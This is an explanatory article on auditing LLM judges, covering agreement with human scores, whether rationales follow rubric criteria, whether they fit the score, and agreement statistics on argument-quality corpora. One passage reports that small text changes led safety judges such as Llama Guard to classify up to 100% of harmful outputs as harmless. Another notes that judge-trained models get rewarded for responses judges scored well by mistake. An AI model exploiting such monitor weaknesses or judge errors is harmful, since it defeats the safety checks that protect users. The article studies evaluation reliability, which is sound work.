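# Auditing LLM judges beyond agreement with human scores: surface, instructional and faithfulness alignment

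## How an LLM judge works and what can be checked about it

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares texts. People use one when a task has no answer key (summaries, essays, medical advice, most of what a chatbot writes) and having humans grade every output would be too slow or expensive. Users mostly check a judge by comparing its scores with human scores on the same texts. A close match is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the judge applied the criteria in its instructions or whether its written reasons support its score.

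### What goes in and what comes out

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge as a function, using a formal description from an earlier survey. The judge takes an item, a set of criteria, a type of evaluation (one item at a time, two side by side, or a whole list) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, and can add an explanation, called the rationale, and suggestions for improvement. A criterion is one quality to judge, with its definition, and the rubric is the full set of criteria and score descriptions.

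An LLM judge's full prompt can fit on half a page. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) gave their judges a comment from an online debate forum, the issue under debate (whether TV is better than books), the commenter's stance, and a definition of one quality, such as clarity. They then asked for a rating of 3 (high), 2 (medium), 1 (low) or "?" (cannot judge). In one version of the prompt, they added a few words asking the model to explain its reasoning.

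*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists 1–3, 1–5 and 1–10 as common scoring scales. A reference answer gives the judge something to check correctness against and, according to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), makes it less likely to favor long or padded responses.

Some rubrics are checklists. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, study judges that give a true-or-false verdict on each criterion separately. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, and the verdicts *z* combine into one score:

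$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

A negative weight works as a penalty. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and triggers the penalty scores (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. Giving the judge all the criteria in one call is cheaper, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. The smaller of the two judges also became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list.

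The wording of the rubric is part of how a judge measures quality, and researchers have been careless with it. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries. The human raters had used a written definition of fluency and a five-point scale. Only one of the three papers gave the judge that definition. Another supplied its own and the third gave none, and the scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100.

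### Scores or preferences, reasons first or last

In single-item (or pointwise) scoring, the judge reads one text and gives it an absolute score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as the usual way to collect preferences, and single-item scoring as the usual way to give a grade that means something by itself, such as a mark for a student's solution. The two formats can disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges score each answer twice, averaged the scores, and found that the higher-scoring answer often did not win the head-to-head comparison. The paper suggests that this is probably because a judge's internal scale is poorly calibrated, and a second answer gives it something to measure against.

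The order of the output also matters, because a language model writes from left to right and everything it has already written influences what comes next. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) warned that a model asked for the score first may choose a number and then write an explanation to match. If the explanation comes first, the model can work through the item before scoring it. The effect on scores can be large. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), one version of GPT-4 gave dialogues a mean score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar.

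The evidence does not really support having a judge give its reasons before its score. Zhang and colleagues used judges' verdicts to train other models, and score-first judging gave the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings. In seven of eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a bad critique and then anchor on it. Many of the differences are small, though, and neither judge was a frontier model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also found better agreement with human raters when the score came first. Its experiments needed only the scores, so generation could stop after 10 tokens (word fragments) per judgment instead of about 150. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, however, dropping the explanation altogether made judgments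 less consistent across most of the tests.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) distinguishes chain-of-thought explanations, which come before the answer, from post-hoc explanations, which come after it. A rationale written after the score cannot have produced that score, but it may still correctly describe what did.

### Where judges are at work in 2026

The most visible use of LLM judges is in benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, says automatic evaluations, often graded by an LLM, are increasingly central to how organisations measure AI. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, includes a test of 220 knowledge-work tasks in which a panel of judges compares outputs in pairs. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores across the updated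 tests rose slightly while the rankings mostly stayed the same, so a small part of any such score depends on the grader.

Judges also supply rewards in training. A model generates several responses, the judge scores them, and training pushes the model towards those that scored well, including any the judge scored well by mistake. A third use is monitoring, where safety judges such as Llama Guard filter a deployed system by classifying users' inputs and the model's responses in real time. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to the text led safety judges to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless.

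### Four objects and three levels of alignment

An auditor of an LLM judge can examine four things: the human score, the judge's score, the judge's rationale and the criteria. *A Three-Level Audit of LLM Alignment for Argument Quality Assessment* (Chen, Yu and Flek, 2026) defines three levels of alignment, each a relation between two of these.

- *Surface alignment* relates the judge's score to the human score. It is high when the two agree on the same items.
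- *Instructional alignment* relates the rationale to the criteria. It is high when the rationale applies the criteria in the judge's instructions and no others.
- *Faithfulness alignment* relates the judge's score to its own rationale. It is high when the rationale supports the score.

A judge that outputs just a number can be audited only at the surface level. Such judges are common. For example, the single-item prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) requires the judge to output one integer from 0 to 9 and nothing else.

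The four objects form six pairs, and the scheme names only three of them. One unnamed relation, whether the *human* scores follow the criteria, constantly causes trouble. Chehbouni and colleagues describe two decades of human evaluation with vague instructions and shifting definitions, and when a judge matches scores of that kind, nobody can say what it has matched. The four objects also leave out the text being judged, and a rationale can apply the right criterion and support its score but still misread that text.

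### A worked example

Sufficiency, for example, is the criterion that an argument's premises are enough to support its conclusion. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) traces it to the informal logic of Johnson and Blair, who in 1977 asked whether the premises supply all the grounds that make the conclusion reasonable to believe. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) made it one of 15 dimensions of argument quality and published 320 arguments rated on all 15. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues simplified the definition for student raters, asking them to assume the reasons are true and then decide whether the conclusion needs any further reason.

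The assumption of truth separates sufficiency from its neighbour, acceptability, which is about whether the premises deserve belief.

Suppose human raters give this invented argument 1 out of 3 for sufficiency: "The city should make its buses free. My neighbour says she would ride the bus more often if it cost nothing." One rider's intention is relevant and believable, but it is far too little evidence to decide a city's transport policy. Here are four possible outputs from a judge.

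| Output | Score | Rationale | Surface | Instructional | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Even if the neighbour would ride more, one person's habits are not enough. The argument needs evidence about other residents and about cost. | pass | pass | pass |
| B | 3 | If the premise is true, it is enough for the conclusion. No other reason is necessary. | **fail** | pass | pass |
| C | 1 | The premise is hearsay. There is no reason to believe the neighbour would really ride more. | pass | **fail** | pass |
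| D | 1 | If the premise is true, it is enough for the conclusion. No other reason is necessary. | pass | pass | **fail** |

B addresses the right question and its score fits its answer, but human raters disagree with it. C matches the human score but judges acceptability instead. That mistake doesn't affect the score for this argument, but it would for an argument whose premises are doubtful but would give ample support if true. D combines B's exact rationale with A's score. Checking only agreement with human scores cannot distinguish A, C and D, and it ranks D above B even though D's score doesn't fit its rationale.

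C passes the faithfulness check only if the check tests whether these reasons would lead a reader to a low score, and not whether they are the right reasons for this criterion. If it tests both, C fails twice for the same fault.

B's failure is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because sufficiency has no fixed threshold. Blair himself later called it a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation. If human raters disagree about how much evidence is enough, a mismatch with their score may reflect a different standard rather than an error.

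### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

The word "faithfulness" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse because an audit of a single judge can involve all three.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in text generation, an output is traditionally considered faithful when the input supports it. A summary that adds a detail missing from the article is unfaithful in this sense. Judges often have to score this property, so "faithfulness" may just be the name of a criterion in the rubric.

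Faithfulness alignment, as Chen and colleagues use the term, concerns the relation between a judge's rationale and its score, not fidelity to a source text. Anyone who has the rationale and the score can check it without access to the model.

Researchers who study explanations usually use "faithfulness" in a more demanding sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A judge's rationale is causally faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the score. Suppose a judge gives a 1 to every argument shorter than thirty words and then writes a rationale to fit. It could print output A for the bus argument and pass all three levels, but the rationale would be causally unfaithful because the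 argument's length determined the score.

Part of the confusion comes from the tests. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that many published tests of faithfulness only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, without examining its internal process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on proxies whose conclusions vary across tasks and models. Some papers also use "causal" more narrowly. In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), causal faithfulness requires the prediction to depend on the generated text of the explanation, which rules out any rationale that follows the score. Under the broader sense, a post-hoc rationale can still qualify if it happens to name the real cause.

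### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same result each time it repeats a judgment, and valid if that result measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take both terms from measurement theory in the social sciences. In their account, random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

A judge can rate consistently and still disagree with human experts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues ran each prompt at least three times on two models that are now obsolete, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. PaLM 2's repeated ratings of the arguments' sufficiency agreed at 0.97 to 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement among the human experts was 0.27. GPT-3.5 was also fairly consistent, at 0.69 to 0.74, but its sufficiency ratings disagreed systematically with the experts' in a comparison limited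 to arguments on which the experts were unanimous.

In the same experiment, PaLM 2's agreement across runs on sufficiency fell to 0.63 when the prompt also asked for an explanation. Adding a request for reasons to a score-only judge's prompt therefore changes the judge to some degree, so an auditor's findings may not fully apply to the original.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured the gap between steadiness and validity more directly, with seven judges in four domains. A good judge should ignore edits that preserve the quality being judged and respond to minimal edits that change it. Among judges with an invariance of at least 0.90, invariance to the quality-preserving edits was 0.945, but sensitivity to the quality-changing edits was 0.319.

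A stronger model does not necessarily help, because the problem may be the question the judge is asked. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to catch false assertions by AI agents working in a team. The judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, so when an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the mistake as the agent's own. The labels of three capable judges led to the same failure when scored the same way.

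Surface alignment is evidence of what measurement theorists call convergent validity, meaning that the judge's score agrees with another measure of the same thing. This evidence can be no better than that other measure. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore tests whether a judge is consistent with itself before comparing it with humans. However, "reliability" can mean different things in different papers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses it as an umbrella term that includes accuracy against human labels, so a judge that scores well on "reliability" there has passed a different test from one that has only been shown to be consistent.

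## The three-level audit of argument quality scoring

Chen and colleagues tested their three-level audit on argument quality scoring, a task where even trained raters often disagree. In their abstract, they report good results at all three levels but give no figures there. The value of those results depends on the human ratings, the prompt and how easy each check was to pass.

### The Dagstuhl-15512 corpus

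The human ratings come from the Dagstuhl-15512 corpus, which Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. It contains 320 comments from online debates, 10 on each side of 16 topics. Wachsmuth and colleagues chose three raters from seven candidates for their agreement in a pilot study. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, who later reused the corpus, describe the three as two PhDs and a PhD student. The raters scored every comment as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on 15 dimensions, or marked it as impossible to assess. They judged 16 comments not to be arguments, which leaves 304.

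One of the 15 dimensions is overall quality. The other 14 fall under three aspects of argumentation:

| Aspect | Main dimension | Specific dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetorical | Effectiveness | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectical (helping to settle a disagreement) | Reasonableness | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

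Chen and colleagues scored 11 dimensions. Their abstract doesn't list them, but they are very probably the taxonomy's specific dimensions, since there are also 11 of those.

The experts' guidelines define each dimension in a sentence or two. A premise meets the low bar for local acceptability if a rater sees no reason not to believe that it may be true. An argument has clarity if its language is correct and unambiguous, and if it avoids needless complexity and stays on the issue. It has global sufficiency if it adequately rebuts the objections one could expect. Despite the name, global sufficiency has little to do with local sufficiency, the criterion from the bus example, and an argument can easily have one without the other.

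The experts did not agree much. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for any number of raters. Alpha averaged 0.40 on the four broader dimensions but only 0.27 on the 11 specific ones, where it ranged from 0.17 (appropriateness and global sufficiency) to 0.41 (local relevance). If Chen and colleagues did use the 11 specific dimensions, they used the part of the corpus with the least reliable human scores.

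### What earlier studies measured

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues were the first to test LLMs as raters on this corpus. They collected ratings from 108 students in addition to the experts' ratings, and tested the models with both the experts' definitions and the students' simplified ones.

Because the humans disagreed so often, the comparison with the models covers only arguments with a unanimous rating. For the experts, this left between 53 and 136 arguments, depending on the dimension. PaLM 2 generally agreed with the humans more than GPT-3.5 did, and its highest alpha was 0.71, on appropriateness and on global relevance. Results varied widely even within a single dimension. On credibility, alpha ranged from 0.08 to 0.62, depending on the model, the prompt and the group of humans. All these figures probably overstate the models' agreement with humans, since arguments that get a unanimous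 rating are presumably the easy ones to rate.

The paper also recommends LLMs as additional raters, because adding five PaLM 2 ratings to those of the three experts raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. This is weak evidence. Adding a single PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha to 0.37, and alpha rose only with further runs of the model, whose ratings are almost perfectly consistent across runs. With three experts and five runs, 10 of the 28 pairs of raters compare PaLM 2 with itself, and those pairs would raise alpha even if the model's ratings had nothing to do with quality.

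In a much larger agreement study, *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open-weight models from five families on a different corpus, Webis-ArgQuality-20, which has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 pairwise comparisons by crowdworkers. For each pair, the model had to judge which argument was logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger, answering only "A", "B" or "Tie". Each model judged every pair three times, and the majority answer counted.

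Ocampo and colleagues then turned the comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each argument *i* a strength γ and assumes that the probability of argument *i* beating argument *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

An argument with twice the strength of its rival should therefore win two comparisons out of three. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best explain the observed wins and losses. Ocampo and colleagues fitted it separately to the human choices and to each judge's choices, then compared the resulting rankings.

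The best judge was Llama-70B with three worked examples in its prompt. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.477 with the human ranking, and it picked the same answer as the crowdworker in 52.9% of comparisons. The paper reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 and calls it moderate agreement.

That kappa is much too high. Ordinary Cohen's kappa is about 0 for a rater who guesses at random or always gives the same answer. In the paper's own tables, however, random guessing gets 0.29 and always choosing the most common answer gets 0.41 to 0.44, so the 0.493 can't be an ordinary kappa. The appendix gives enough information to work out the usual one. On logical quality, the crowdworkers chose A, B and Tie in 44.6%, 41.0% and 14.4% of comparisons, and Llama-70B chose them in 64.7%, 31.4% and 3.8%. Two raters with these habits would agree by chance about 42% of the time, and the actual agreement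 was 53%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.53 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.19$$

The other two dimensions give almost the same value, which most researchers would call slight agreement. Another judge, Mistral-22B, chose argument B in about nine out of ten comparisons when given no examples. Its ranking was, if anything, slightly negatively correlated with the human ranking, yet its reported kappa was 0.381.

We can't easily tell how much of the low agreement is due to the judges, because only one crowdworker assessed each pair and nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Ocampo and colleagues also worry that a model may judge an argument's logic by how confident the argument sounds, or let rhetoric affect that judgment. The judges returned only a label, so their outputs can't be used to check whether this happened.

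### Definition-based and structural rationale prompting

Chen and colleagues compare two ways of asking for a score. In definition-based prompting, the judge gets the argument and the definition of a dimension and returns a rating. The basic prompt of Mirzakhmedova and colleagues works this way, with one dimension per prompt. *ConQRet* (2024) put the definitions of all 15 dimensions into a single prompt, which takes one call per argument instead of 15. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation tasks, uses the same corpus and gives the model the argument and the name and definition of the dimension. In all these cases, the model has to work out how to turn the definition into a score.

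Structural rationale prompting adds a step in between:

1. The judge receives the argument and the dimensions to assess.
2. It writes a structured justification.
3. Only then does it assign the scores.

The abstract doesn't describe the structure, but a prompt printed in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows what such instructions can look like. The judge compares two arguments about a moral dilemma on all fifteen dimensions, which are divided into three groups. Each dimension comes with a question, such as whether the premises bear on the conclusion. The judge must weigh both arguments on every dimension in a group before giving a verdict on that group, and then gives an overall verdict. It must also ignore length and writing style except where a dimension calls for them.

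A comment in the Dagstuhl corpus defends books against television on the ground that "books has its fixed place in every humans heart". In two invented outputs, a definition-based judge gives only a score of 1 for local sufficiency, while a judge that must write a justification before scoring gives the same score but also explains it. The explanation is that lasting affection for books is a point in their favour, but the comment doesn't compare them with television and so gives too little support for the claim that books are better. An auditor can check this reasoning as well as the score.

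The two kinds of prompt differ in at least two ways, since the structural one asks for written reasons and also dictates how to organise them. An experiment by Ocampo and colleagues gives only a hint about which matters more, because it used different models and a different corpus. One of their prompts listed the specific dimensions with definitions and told the model to think step by step, but allowed only "A", "B" or "Tie" as a reply. Adding the list barely changed Llama-70B's agreement with the crowdworkers (52.4%, against 52.3% without it) and lowered the smaller Llama-8B's from 42.7% to 37.0%. Listing the criteria seems to help little when the judge has no room to write about them.

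### What Chen and colleagues found

At the surface level, structural rationale prompting "substantially" improved agreement with the human annotations over definition-based prompting. The abstract doesn't report the size of the improvement or the measure of agreement. The result is also slightly at odds with the mixed evidence on asking for reasons before the score. It may be that the structure helped and the order did not, but testing that would require a third prompt that asks for free-form reasons before the score.

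At the instructional level, the rationales generally followed the instructions, and at the faithfulness level they were highly consistent with the scores. Chen and colleagues tested several LLMs, but the abstract doesn't name them or specify whether people or another model graded the rationales. This matters because rationale graders also make mistakes.

Only the surface result compares prompts. "Generally" and "highly" describe how the structured judges did on their own, so it is hard to know whether that is impressive. Perhaps any capable model that explains itself would do as well.

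### Does the prompt make the checks easy to pass?

The second-level check probably measures, to a large extent, how well the judge follows its prompt. The prompt tells the judge to give justifications based on the criteria, and the check tests whether the justifications follow those criteria. Any model that is good at following instructions will write about clarity where the prompt requests it. If the grader only looks for the right topic in the right place, the check measures how well the model follows the requested format.

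A stricter grader would check whether the rationale applies the criterion's definition. The Dagstuhl taxonomy suits this test because acceptability, relevance and sufficiency each appear in it twice with different meanings. Global sufficiency, for example, is about whether an argument deals with likely objections. If a judge scoring it writes that the premises are not sufficient to support the conclusion, the judge has used the right word but assessed local sufficiency. Only a loose grader would pass this rationale, so a finding that rationales "generally" follow the criteria could mean different things depending on how strict the grader was.

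Even a strict check can miss a judge whose scores depend on something other than the criteria it was given. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested judges on 27,756 persuasive arguments with controlled variation in the side they took. The judges scored bare assertions that matched what they had learned in training above well-crafted arguments for the other side, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. Inflated ratings for claims that matched the model's prior beliefs made up 88% of the failures. The same problem appeared in essay grading and debate judging. A judge with this bias could still fill in a template with suitable remarks about clarity and arrangement, and so pass the second level every time.

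The second level is still useful. A pass rules out a judge that ignores its criteria altogether, and a structured rationale is easier to grade strictly because the grader knows where to look. But the check needs a comparison. Grading rationales from a prompt that only asks for an explanation, like the one Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used, would show how much the structure contributes. Chen and colleagues could also mix in rationales written for the wrong dimension and count how many the grader passes.

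The third level is probably even easier to pass. The judge writes its justification before its score, and the justification usually contains a verdict, such as "the premises are not enough". To fail, the judge would have to choose a score on the three-point scale that contradicts that verdict.

*Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (2026) removed parts of human tutors' explanations of their grades and examined how the scores reconstructed from those explanations changed. Removing the rubric-level information changed the reconstructed scores considerably, but removing the evidence cited from the student's work made very little difference. If the same is true of LLM rationales, a grader could find a score well supported just because the rationale uses the rubric's words for that score, regardless of the evidence it cites.

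### Rationales that are wrong about the argument

An LLM judge can pass all three levels of the audit even if it praises a comment for citing three studies when the comment cites none. Comparing the judge's score with the human score reveals some of these errors, but only when they change the judge's score.

*Can LLMs Really Judge?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a closely related ability. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that can produce correct answers may still be unable to tell valid reasoning from a plausible mistake. When several models debate to test this ability, the growing transcript distracts them, and they tend to drift towards the majority answer. Wang and colleagues therefore keep only the best-supported rationale for each candidate answer, so that the choice depends on the quality of the reasons rather than the answer's popularity.

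In knowledge tasks, the models were susceptible to plausible misinformation. In reasoning tasks, they had some ability to identify the better reasoning, but it was fragile under pressure. The abstract gives no figures, and the tasks involved finding right answers rather than scoring arguments. The result is still relevant to the audit because a judge that accepts plausible falsehoods will misjudge local acceptability and then write a sensible-looking rationale for its score.

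*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap in debates with people. The models argued coherently and changed some people's minds, but they failed to show that they understood the quality of arguments or even whether an argument had supporting premises. A judge's fluent discussion of premises and conclusions is therefore poor evidence that it has read the argument correctly, and an audit needs someone to compare the rationale with the text.

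### How far one corpus carries

The Dagstuhl corpus has only 304 arguments, so an agreement rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and more if arguments on the same topic resemble one another. Some models may also have seen the ratings in training, since they have been public since 2017 and *ArgBench* counts the corpus among the best-known datasets for this task. Ocampo and colleagues raise the same concern about their own corpus, and note that of their five model families, only OLMo has fully disclosed training data.

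Results may not carry over to other ways of measuring argument quality. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of 83 papers, finds that reliable assessment is hard because researchers mean many different things by quality and people perceive it differently. In *Belief Engine* (2026), a system for tracking the stances of LLM agents in a debate, the strength scores an LLM assigned to 97 arguments from another corpus had a correlation of only 0.089 with the crowd's quality ratings. A classifier reached 0.720 on the full sample of 100. The LLM was not using the 2017 taxonomy, so this doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, but it shows how badly an argument judge can do in a different setup.

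Mirzakhmedova and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that argument quality may be a worst case because it is so subjective, and that LLMs should do at least as well on tasks where people agree more. This is plausible for surface alignment, since more consistent human scores are easier to match. But instructional and faithfulness alignment could easily be worse on those tasks. When definitions are loose, a grader can accept almost any sensible remark as an application of the criterion. A rationale for marking a maths solution has to identify the step that went wrong, so a judge's mistakes are much easier to detect.

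## Agreement with human scores: how it is measured and what it leaves untested

Surface alignment, the match between a judge's scores and human scores, is hard to interpret because the same ratings can yield high or low agreement depending on the statistic and how ties are handled. Changing the rating scale can also change the ratings themselves.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same label. When the labels are pass and fail, four counts describe the whole comparison. TP is the number of items both pass and TN the number both fail. FP counts items that only the judge passes, and FN items that only the human passes. With *N* items in total, percent agreement is

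$$p_o = \frac{TP + TN}{N}$$

Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. If the human passes a share π of the items and the judge a share π̂, then

$$p_e = \pi\hat{\pi} + (1-\pi)(1-\hat{\pi}), \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Suppose humans pass 90 of 100 answers and the judge passes all 100. They agree on 90 answers, so percent agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is also 90% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0), so kappa is 0. That seems right, since this judge could have produced the same verdicts without reading the answers.

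Another judge passes 85 of the 90 good answers and fails 5 of the 10 bad ones. Its agreement is also 90%, but chance agreement is only 82% and kappa is 0.44. Percent agreement doesn't distinguish a judge that catches half the bad answers from one that catches none.

Kappa is unreliable when almost every item has the same label, because chance agreement approaches 1 and a handful of disagreements can push kappa to zero. If the human and the judge each fail two answers out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96% and kappa is slightly negative. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. A kappa based on two failures provides very little information about agreement, and the remedy is to collect more failing items.

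### Several statistics that are really one

Papers on LLM judges often report several coefficients side by side, as if each one confirmed the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that on pass/fail data five of the common ones are the same number. Pearson's *r*, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient all reduce to

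$$\phi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks. Ranking binary data only relabels the two values, which leaves Pearson's *r* unchanged. Kendall's τ-b is based on the number of pairs of items that the two raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders. Here those counts are TP × TN and FP × FN, so their difference is the numerator of the formula. The equivalence fails only if one rater gives every item the same label, like the judge that passes everything, because phi is then undefined.

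Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of two, but a different denominator. It is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal when the judge and the human pass the same share of items. An example from Rao and Callison-Burch has 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 30 true negatives. Agreement is 70%, kappa is 0.40 and phi is 0.41. Kappa and phi differ slightly because the judge passes 60% of the items and the human passes 50%.

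Swapping the 10 and the 20 turns the lenient judge into a strict one but leaves all three figures the same. To know which way a judge errs, we need the four counts, or at least precision (the share of the judge's passes that are correct) and recall (the share of true passes it finds).

### Which statistic for which kind of score

The equivalence holds only for two labels. On scales with more labels, the coefficients differ, and the right one depends on what the judge outputs. The table follows the recommendations of Rao and Callison-Burch and adds absolute agreement for numeric scores.

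| Judge's output | Suitable statistic | Point to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Percent agreement, kappa and the four counts | What to do with criteria that nearly every item passes |
| A wins, B wins or tie | Percent agreement and kappa | Whether ties count |
| Ordered scale, such as 1–5 | Weighted kappa | How much worse a large miss is than a small one |
| Continuous score | Correlation for order, intraclass correlation for absolute agreement | Whether the actual numbers matter |
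| Several raters, or gaps in the ratings | Krippendorff's alpha | How to measure the distance between two ratings |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With *o* as the observed share of items in each combination of ratings, *e* as the share expected by chance, and a penalty *w* that usually grows with the square of the distance between the ratings,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

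Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement.

Correlation is the riskiest choice for an ordered scale because it is unaffected by constant errors. Suppose humans give three essays 1, 2 and 3, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. Pearson's *r* is a perfect 1, although the two never give the same mark. Weighted kappa is only 0.25. The intraclass correlation, which measures the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items, is 0.33 because constant differences between raters count towards the total. Pearson's *r* is the relevant figure if the marks only serve to rank the essays, but it is badly misleading if 3 is the pass mark, because the judge passes all three essays and the humans pass only one.

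How a study treats abstentions can also change the measured agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers and found that the papers rarely explain how they treat ties, refusals and "cannot assess" verdicts. In their 100-item example, the same ratings give 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42 when items on which either side abstains are dropped, 70% and 0.39 when abstentions count as fails, and 60% and 0.37 when abstentions are a third label.

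Overall agreement also depends on how the criteria are combined, which a single number doesn't show. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with one common, easy criterion (kappa 0.9) and one rare, hard one (kappa 0.2). Averaging the two gives 0.55, but they estimate that pooling all the decisions into one calculation gives about 0.85. A judge could therefore have a high overall kappa despite agreeing poorly with humans on the rare criterion.

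### How far kappa falls below raw agreement

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labelled with expert human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

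On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement rate. Norman and colleagues call this gap kappa deflation and attribute it to chance agreement.

Chance probably explains only a small part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, since there are three possible labels (A, B and tie). At that level, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48, which corresponds to raw agreement of 65%. This is probably because their raw figure leaves out every comparison the humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Much of the "deflation" would then come from judges disagreeing with humans about ties. Balanced labels also lower chance agreement, though Norman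 and colleagues write that they raise it.

RewardBench supports this reading. Its human labels have no ties, and its average gap was 10 points, close to the roughly 9 that the correction for chance would produce by itself. So the advice to report kappa is sound, but 33 to 41 points is not a good estimate of how much chance inflates agreement.

In the same experiment, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, a more worrying result for anyone choosing a judge. Part of the reason is that all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie within 13.5 points of each other, so small differences decide the order, while on JudgeBench they are spread over 60 points. MT-Bench also measures agreement with human preference and JudgeBench measures correctness, and a judge can be good at one and poor at the other.

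### When more than one rating is reasonable

All these statistics compare the judge with a human label, usually a single "gold" label per item that combines several ratings, often by majority vote. This assumes that each item has one right rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that many items don't. A comment may be toxic in one context and friendly teasing in another, or the definition of toxicity may not settle the case. This differs from ordinary disagreement between raters because a single careful rater can consider both answers reasonable.

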